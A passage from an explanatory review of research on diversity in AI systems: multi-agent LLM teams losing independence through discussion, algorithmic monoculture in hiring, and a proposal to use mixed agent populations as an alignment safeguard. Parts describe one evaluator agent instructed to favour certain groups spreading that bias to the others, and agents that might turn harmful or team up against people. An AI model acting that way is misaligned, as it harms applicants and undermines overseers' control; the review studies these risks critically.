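Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound for an uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. More varied candidates could not have found solutions that the old formulation excluded.

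Many of these mathematical problems may also be smooth in the later stages. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that tuning the numerical settings of one program from the middle of a run often matched or beat the run's final result. This kind of tuning usually doesn't need stepping stones, though finding a new program structure may.

### Finding out whether a search needs variety

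How much variety helps depends on the problem, so engineers have to test it on their own problems. A fair test compares the archive with greedy search from several independent starts and gives each method the same number of candidates. Comparing the archive with a search that can't undo mistakes, as two of the ablations above do, exaggerates the value of variety.

The winning candidate's ancestry also helps show whether the archive mattered. If every ancestor was the best candidate at the time, greedy search could have followed the same path, and the archive only used up budget. If some ancestors were clearly worse than the best candidate at the time, greedy search would have discarded them. It might still have found another path, so the comparison is still needed.

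Deliberate variety is necessary if greedy search keeps failing, restarts don't help, and nobody can supply a better score, starting point or formulation. The hard maze comes closest to meeting these conditions, at least for a designer who doesn't know the route. For the mathematical problems tested so far, keeping the archive varied is usually optional, and it can worsen results when the budget is too small to develop many kinds of candidate at once.

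## Keeping the members of an AI team independent

Many AI systems are teams of language models, called agents. Each agent takes a role, such as checking code for security flaws, and reads the others' work before the team decides. The agents may have similar blind spots from the start, or they may differ at first and become alike by reading one another's work. A developer can respond to similar blind spots by using different models. If discussion makes the agents alike, the developer has to change what they read and when.

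### Telling the two causes apart

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated the causes by pairing each group run with a solo run of the same agents. They gave 25 copies of one model different roles, such as nurse or accountant, and different opinions on a contested question, such as whether immigration should increase. In the group run, the agents read one another's arguments and answered again, for ten rounds in total. In the solo run, each agent also answered ten times but saw only its own previous argument. Both runs started from the same first answers, so the solo run shows how much variety the agents lose without contact.

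A separate model placed each answer on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The variance of the 25 positions measured the team's variety:

| | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working alone (36 runs) | 0.573 | 0.324 |
| Agents in a group (108 runs) | 0.573 | 0.113 |

Variance fell by 0.46 in the groups and by 0.25 when the agents worked alone, so discussion accounted for a little under half of the groups' loss. Without the solo comparison, the whole loss would have seemed to come from discussion. The solo loss occurred almost entirely between the first two rounds. Part of it may come from the instructions, because only the first round told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. The rest probably reflects the model's own leanings, which can't be removed by changing which agents read each other.

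Groups ended with less varied opinions than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, even though opinions were balanced at the start and simple averaging would have left the agents near neutral. The models were small (7 to 8 billion weights) and the questions have no correct answer, so the study shows that discussion reduces independence but not that it makes teams less accurate.

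### Evidence for mixing models

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared four levels of variety among agents on seven benchmarks, using the same number of model calls at each team size. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. A persona is a role described in the prompt, such as "careful logician".

| What differs between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones (vote / debate) | Best accuracy at any team size (vote / debate) |
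|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 / 16 | 65.5% / 65.5% |
| Personas | 8 / 12 | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Models | 4 / 4 | 71.5% / 71.3% |
| Models and personas | 2 / 2 | 76.9% / 77.4% |

Personas added almost nothing when all the agents used one model, but about five or six points when the models differed.

However, the comparison is biased towards mixed teams, because the figures for identical agents are averages over three teams, one for each model. If those teams scored 80, 65 and 50 percent, a mixed team that scored 70 percent would beat their average of 65 but do worse than the team that used only the best model.

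The result for two voters is also hard to attribute to variety. Two voters either agree or tie, so breaking ties at random gives a pair the average accuracy of its members. Unless the system broke ties better than randomly, the pair did well because of which two models it contained, or because the personas improved each model individually.

Yang and colleagues explain the gains by the number of distinct lines of reasoning in a team's answers. They turn each answer into a vector, calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, and divide the table of similarities by the number of answers. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of the result, the estimated number of distinct lines is

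K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ

Identical answers give K* = 1, and n unrelated answers give K* = n. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so their K* is 1.38. On a set of science questions, mixing models and personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.52 and voting accuracy from 81.3 to 87.5 percent. But in debates, personas alone raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 while accuracy fell slightly, so a team can reason in more varied ways without becoming more accurate.

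Other studies suggest that the choice of members matters more than the debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams. In one comparison, three models debating for three rounds did no better than a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. The members' individual strength explained the results better than the number of model families in a team. Mixing did help some weaker teams. On knowledge questions, the team beat its own best member by at least 10 points in 19 combinations of team and task.

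Mixing models can also make a team's score much lower. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested mixed teams of ten agents, five from each of two models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than the better of the two unmixed teams. On difficult arithmetic, debates between Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7 percent, while Qwen agents alone scored 58.8 percent. But Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0 percent together, far above the 39.3 and 20.7 percent of the unmixed teams. Agents in mixed teams adopted the most common answer about as often as agents in unmixed ones.

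The results are more favourable when the aim is a range of ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams of three agents write research proposals and measured the variety of the proposals on each topic with the Vendi score, which uses the same calculation as K*.

| Team | DeepSeek-V3 only | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
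| Senior experts from different fields | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| A leader with two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 (not statistically significant) |
| Equal first-year students, 5 topics | 2.76 | 2.64 (not statistically significant) |
| Equal first-year students, 20 topics | 2.76 | 3.40 |

The two results for students conflict. The larger test is more reliable, and variety rose on 19 of its 20 topics. The mixed teams in the smaller test also wrote only half as many proposals per topic, which tends to lower the score. Mixing models therefore seems to restore variety of ideas, although another model used alone might have been more varied than DeepSeek-V3.

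### Evidence that mixing isn't enough

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams that worked together for five rounds on code, hiring or peer review. In each round the agents gave a score, such as how ready a program was for use, and then received the others' comments or a summary of them. The study defines three changes between rounds:

- Conformity: the variance of the agents' scores falls.
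- Polarization: the average score moves closer to the nearer end of the scale.
- Inertia: the average score changes less than it did in the previous step.

Suppose four reviewers score a program from 1 to 5:

| Round | Scores | Variance | Average | Distance to nearer end | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.25 | 3.50 | 1.50 | – |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
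| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.19 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

This team shows all three, as did the real teams on average. In most settings, the variance fell to about half its initial value or less, and the last change in the average was at most about a fifth of the first. Polarization was weaker, at no more than half a point.

None of this is necessarily bad. If a programmer fixes the faults that reviewers point out, the reviewers should end up agreeing that the program is ready. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also looked for harm:

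- In coding, discussion reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some flaws, such as unsafe web redirects, became more common in code that the reviewers had approved, and many of these were the same for different models.
- In hiring, the researchers told one of four evaluators to favour certain ethnic groups and genders, and removed the instruction after two rounds. The other evaluators had picked up the bias by then, and it persisted.
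- In peer review of 1,950 conference papers, the gap between the scores of favoured and disfavoured research areas widened from round to round.

Ganesh and colleagues then tried two remedies. Repeating each run with ten random seeds changed the scores and the details of the code, but the same harms appeared. Using different models for different roles didn't remove the harms either. The researchers conclude that neither remedy offers a noticeable benefit.

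The study reports no solo runs, so some of the narrowing might have occurred without discussion. The hiring experiment also doesn't test for shared blind spots, because the researchers planted the bias. The experiment shows that even agents that are different models can adopt a bias from what they read.

### How both results can hold

Mixing models can raise average accuracy without removing the failures they share. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 100 security flaws. All three miss the same five, and each misses 15 that the other two catch. Three copies of one model miss 20 flaws, while a majority vote of the three different models misses only five. By the measure Yang and colleagues used, mixing clearly succeeds, since accuracy rises from 80 to 95 percent. But every team built from these models still misses the same five flaws, and an attacker needs only one of them.

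The tasks also differ. Yang and colleagues used exam questions, where the other agents can outvote a mistake that only one agent makes. Chen and colleagues counted distinct ideas, and Tieman and Markou found that models with more varied ideas don't necessarily share fewer mistakes.

An experiment with four kinds of team could settle how much mixing helps. Researchers would plant known flaws in programs and ask each team to find them, with the same number of model calls:

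| | Members work alone | Members read one another |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the best model | Team 1 | Team 2 |
| Different models, equally accurate | Team 3 | Team 4 |

They would measure average accuracy and count the flaws that every member of a team misses. If Team 3 has fewer of these shared misses than Team 1, mixing provides some independence. If Team 4 has much less of an advantage over Team 2, discussion removes most of that independence. If Teams 1 and 3 miss the same flaws, the developer needs another kind of check, such as automated tests or a human reviewer.

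The evidence so far doesn't show that teams generally need to mix different models. Discussion reduces variety by default, which matters when members are supposed to catch one another's mistakes, but an easy remedy is to record each member's answer before it reads the others. Mixing is necessary only if copies of the best model share a serious blind spot, a different model lacks it, and no simpler check would find the errors.

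### Building a panel

1. Measure how the candidates' errors overlap on the task itself. *Which Models Work Well Together?* found that a few hundred questions with known answers were enough to choose a good team. Count how often all the members are wrong together, because an average correlation can hide this. The nine judges tested by Kohli were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

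2. Choose models that are accurate and make different mistakes, with more weight on accuracy. The selection method in *Which Models Work Well Together?* gave differences in errors about an eighth of the weight it gave accuracy. It picked the same team as accuracy alone on four of seven benchmarks, and gained 1.9 points on average on the other three. Since accurate models tend to share mistakes, simply taking the top three can produce a redundant team.

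3. Collect every member's judgement before discussion. In the study by Fadel and colleagues, groups had already undergone 62 to 69 percent of their eventual loss of variance by the second round. Later rounds can supply arguments, but they shouldn't count as new votes. Independent first answers don't guarantee a varied final product. When Chen and colleagues had teams of senior researchers start by writing separately, the variety of their final proposals fell from 3.13 to 2.67.

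4. Limit who reads whom, and for how long. The evidence for sparse communication is weak. Agents that each read about six others kept more variety than agents that read all 24 (0.165 against 0.075), but a different network with about as many links ended at 0.097. The hiring experiment gives a better reason for limits, since one biased agent influenced all the others. Fadel and colleagues also tried prompts that protected minority views, which mostly delayed the loss by about one round, so a short discussion is safer than a long one.

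5. Test again after interaction, and compare the result with solo runs in which each member reconsiders its own answer. Gradient Institute advises treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. The 53 one-sided runs support this advice, because those agents agreed on questions that have no correct answer.

Suppose a company wants two models to label invoices as valid or fraudulent, with an employee deciding whenever they disagree. It tests three candidates on 400 old invoices. Model A is right on 90 percent, B on 88 percent and C on 85 percent. The company measures overlap with Yule's Q, the statistic used in *Which Models Work Well Together?*:

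Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

Q is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and approaches 1 as one model's errors come to contain all of the other's.

| Pair | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 342 | 18 | 10 | 30 | 0.97 |
| A and C | 312 | 48 | 28 | 12 | 0.47 |
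| B and C | 306 | 46 | 34 | 14 | 0.47 |

A and B are the most accurate models, but they share 30 mistakes that the employee would never see. A and C share only 12, but the employee has to check 76 invoices instead of 28. The company therefore avoids 18 mistakes by doing 48 extra checks. Choosing C over B is worthwhile if a mistake costs the company more than about 2.7 checks.

A majority vote of all three would be a poor substitute. If all three are wrong on 10 invoices, the vote is wrong on 36, only four fewer than A alone. On 20 of those 36, C is right but A and B outvote it.

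The company then lets A and C read each other's reasons and answer again. Suppose both are wrong on 22 invoices after this discussion, but on only 13 if each reconsiders alone. The discussion has then hidden about nine mistakes from the employee, so the company should use the first answers to decide which invoices the employee checks.

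## Keeping different AI systems in use across a society

A company can choose the members of its own AI team, but nobody chooses the mix of models that a whole economy uses. Each employer or bank picks the system that works best for itself, and many may pick the same one.

### When a better shared model leads to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can each gain by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm and still make worse hires overall. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or the shared algorithm. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Their rankings are identical if both use the algorithm and independent otherwise.

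Suppose there are three candidates, and both firms care only about getting the best one. With a firm's own evaluator, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, so the best candidate comes first 57 percent of the time. The algorithm is slightly better. Each wrong pair makes a ranking 2.2 times less likely, and the best candidate comes first 60 percent of the time. The table shows how often the firms hire the best candidate:

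| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Only Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.1% | 89.4% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.8% | 43.8% | 87.6% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, both end up worse off than if it had never existed. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, which happens 12.4 percent of the time, both firms miss that person. A firm's own evaluator makes this mistake 14.3 percent of the time, but when the firms evaluate candidates separately, they both miss the best one only 11.6 percent of the time.

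Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such an algorithm exists however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

To see why, imagine an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own, weaker evaluator. A firm that keeps its own evaluator would do better if its rival did the same, so both firms would do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a reason to adopt it, but both would still be better off without it.

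The conditions don't always hold. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and with some kinds of error a firm is better off using the same ranking as its rival. The losses in the paper's examples are also small. One is about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire drops from 0.552 to 0.551.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their rankings selfishly, the best possible set of choices is at most twice as good as the result. The proof assumes that every ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and the limit becomes looser if the rankings are systematically biased. A factor of two would still be a large loss, but it is the worst case.

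### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Shared models might also shut the same people out everywhere, which researchers call systemic exclusion. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 language models that rated 60 résumés. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent received none. If every firm had used the same model, 75 percent would have received none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, but far from all of it.

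Some of that 20 percent may be unsuitable applicants whom 20 good human recruiters would also have rejected, so not all of it is harm. The figure reflects how much the models agree, whether or not they are right.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, screened all of them with models that score how applicants play online games. On average, the models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications, which the researchers treat as rejection. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were rejected for all four, compared with about 3 percent if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate. Of those who applied for ten, 4 percent were rejected every time, compared with almost nobody if the decisions had been independent.

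Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections were about as common as they would have been if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had made the applicants equally appealing, which gave employers little basis for agreeing about them. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job, and competent employers would often agree about them even without sharing software. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much of the excess came from sharing a vendor.

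Part of the cause may be shared data rather than shared models. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor session can affect every application in that period. Letting applicants replay the games sooner might help them more than adding another vendor would.

The vendor's models also differed from one another. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

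### Why a shared model may help applicants

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, argue that such counts ignore how employers respond. If the number of jobs is fixed, firms fill the same number whichever models they use, so the same number of people go without. The choice of models changes who gets hired and where. Under a shared model, an applicant with a high score gets offers from every firm and can take the best one. With separate models, each applicant's offers come from fewer firms, and many people have to accept a job they like less. On average, applicants therefore get jobs they like more under the shared model.

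Not everyone gains when firms all use the same model. Some strong applicants who would almost certainly find a job if firms judged them separately may find none if the shared model underrates them. Firms that share a model also hire weaker applicants. When many firms evaluate applicants separately, nearly all the jobs go to the strongest, because each of them needs only one high score. This result holds only if very large errors are rare.

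Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job. As predicted, applicants got their best average matches when all the firms used one model. Sending many applications also helped less, since applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person only about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely if firms ranked people at random. However, firms hired the strongest applicants when they used the newest models, even though those models make more similar errors than a random selection of models does. Accuracy mattered more than variety here, as it did for many ensembles and teams.

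The argument about a fixed number of places fits jobs and university admissions better than loans, because a bank may lend to everyone above a certain score. If all banks share a model that underrates someone, that person gets no loan, and the loan doesn't necessarily go to someone else.

Raghavan, who co-wrote the original result, now thinks most objections to monoculture fail. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that a single model could combine the information that separate models hold. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired best when they all used the average of their separate estimates. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and those that shared one ordinary estimate did worse. But pooling everything firms know about candidates may be too expensive in practice.

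The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most convincing is that a single shared system can fail to learn which options are good. Suppose a hiring platform recommends whoever has the best record so far. If the first few graduates of a new college happen to do badly, the platform stops recommending its graduates and never discovers that most are good. With several separate platforms, at least one would probably see better early results and keep recommending them. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, groups with separate records identified the better of two options more often than one group with a shared record.

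A shared platform could avoid this by deliberately trying options it knows little about, so separate platforms aren't strictly necessary. But an employer who wants the best candidate today has little reason to accept an experiment that mainly helps later employers.

### Using AI agents to check one another

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, Hector Zenil's group, propose a mixed population of AI agents with different goals as a safeguard. They argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI system will act in line with human values. They call this mixture agentic neurodivergence. For example, one agent might follow strict rules while another tries to produce the best outcomes. If one began to act harmfully, the others could oppose it.

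The impossibility proof appears in the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. It relies on Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program and any input.
2. Build an AI agent that runs the program in the background. If the program stops, the agent's answers settle on a constant value. If it never stops, the answers keep changing.
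3. Suppose some procedure could tell, for every possible agent, whether its answers will settle.
4. Applied to this agent, the procedure would reveal whether the program stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such procedure exists.

The group adds that a system built to control the agent would have similar limits, and so would any system built to control that one.

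This rules out a universal test, but guarantees about particular systems are still possible. A program that prints one word and ends will clearly stop, even though no method can determine whether each possible program stops. Engineers could restrict themselves to designs whose important properties they can prove, although this would be very hard for a large language model. They can also set limits outside the system, as when a bank refuses all transfers above $1,000, whatever the AI agent requesting them computes.

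Settling is also different from being aligned, because an agent's answers may settle on something harmful or keep changing harmlessly. Being unable to predict every possible agent doesn't prevent people from steering the one they have built, so the supplement is wrong to conclude that steering an AI system is impossible "for exactly the same reason". The proof also applies equally to a single agent and a population of agents, so it gives no reason to trust the population more.

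Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had AI models debate ten ethical topics, producing 1,029 comments. In one set of debates, a human expert challenged a group of commercial models. In the other, two open models were assigned to challenge the rest. The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, while the open models often changed theirs and expressed a wider range of views. The researchers conclude that this diversity makes a population more resilient.

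The two sets of debates used different models and different challengers, so the cause of the difference in results is unclear. The results describe opinions and tone, and don't show that any agent stopped another from doing harm. Agents that change their minds easily might give in to a harmful agent, just as evaluators in the hiring teams described earlier picked up one member's bias.

### Does the risk fall exponentially?

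The group also claims that the chance of every agent turning harmful falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), states that this claim assumes the agents are independent and have unrelated goals.

Suppose each of five agents has a 10 percent chance of turning harmful. If those risks are independent, the chance that all five turn harmful is 1 in 100,000, as with the five lending models earlier. But if half of each agent's risk comes from a shared cause that would turn all five harmful at once, such as a flaw in a common pretrained model, that chance is at least 5 percent.

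| What happens among the five agents | Independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All turn harmful | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| At least three turn harmful | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| At least one turns harmful | 41% | 28% |

With the shared cause, the chance that all the agents turn harmful stays at about 5 percent, however many there are. Giving agents different goals doesn't remove shared causes. Models from different companies already share many mistakes, and the 2025 version itself suggests that similarities among the commercial models may come from biases in their training data.

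The last row matters if one harmful agent can do serious damage before the others react. Adding agents then raises the risk, since the chance that at least one of ten independent agents turns harmful is 65 percent. A varied population is safer only if the other agents notice the danger and are both inclined and able to prevent it.

Agents with different goals might also fight over resources, harm bystanders or team up against people. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that uncontrolled variety can increase risk, and say that the open models need more governance. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment problem*, Zenil said that the proposal doesn't mean letting systems behave however they want. He called the experiment a "proof of principle" and said that resolving conflict is one of his long-term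 research goals.

This is a reasonable description of early work, but it doesn't answer the objection. If imperfect governance is enough to keep a population of agents safe, it may also be enough for a single well-tested system. To choose between them, researchers would have to give both the same oversight and measure how much harm each does.

### Several valid answers to one question

Variety may also matter to people who use AI to learn about the world. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model makes available. Suppose millions of students ask a model why the Roman Empire fell, and it always gives invasions as the cause. The answer is defensible, but few of them will hear about civil wars or money problems. In tests across two domains, leading models often repeated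 a small set of standard answers even though many others were valid.

Using several companies' models may not solve this, since they could all favour the same explanation, whereas a single model could solve it by presenting several. Variety among the answers a person sees is therefore a separate goal from variety among models.

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) trace some of the narrowing to how developers treat disagreement. Suppose five people label an online comment, and two recognise an insult that the other three miss. A majority vote records the comment as harmless, and the training data no longer show that anyone disagreed. If the two knew the slang, the vote has made the data less accurate as well as less fair to the people insulted.

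Keeping disagreement takes time, and not every disagreement is informative. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore ask developers to decide which perspectives are relevant to a task and to record the reasons behind people's judgements. They also note that several systems can each ignore minority views and still make different mistakes, if each learned from a different majority.

### Technical arguments and arguments about values

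In the King's College London announcement, Zenil calls diversity "morally desirable" as well as technically advantageous. These claims need different support, and most arguments for variety across a society combine the two:

| Argument for variety | Technical question | Question of values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models lead to better hires | How much do firms lose by sharing a model, and would pooling their information prevent it? | Do better hires matter more than applicants getting jobs they prefer? |
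| Separate models exclude fewer people | How many rejections come from shared software, and how many from real differences in suitability? | Does everyone deserve some chance? |
| Different agents keep one another in check | Does a mixed population prevent more harm than one well-tested system? | Which goals should the agents have, and who decides? |
| People should see several valid answers | Which valid answers do models leave out? | When is a range of views worth more than one clear answer? |

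The second row shows that people can agree on the facts and still disagree widely. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject the whole system if an alternative that imposed little burden would reduce such exclusion. She favours adding some randomness to each firm's screening, which would spread chances more widely without requiring different models. Hedden and Raghavan reply that better-qualified applicants have a stronger claim to a job, so fairness may not require giving everyone a chance.
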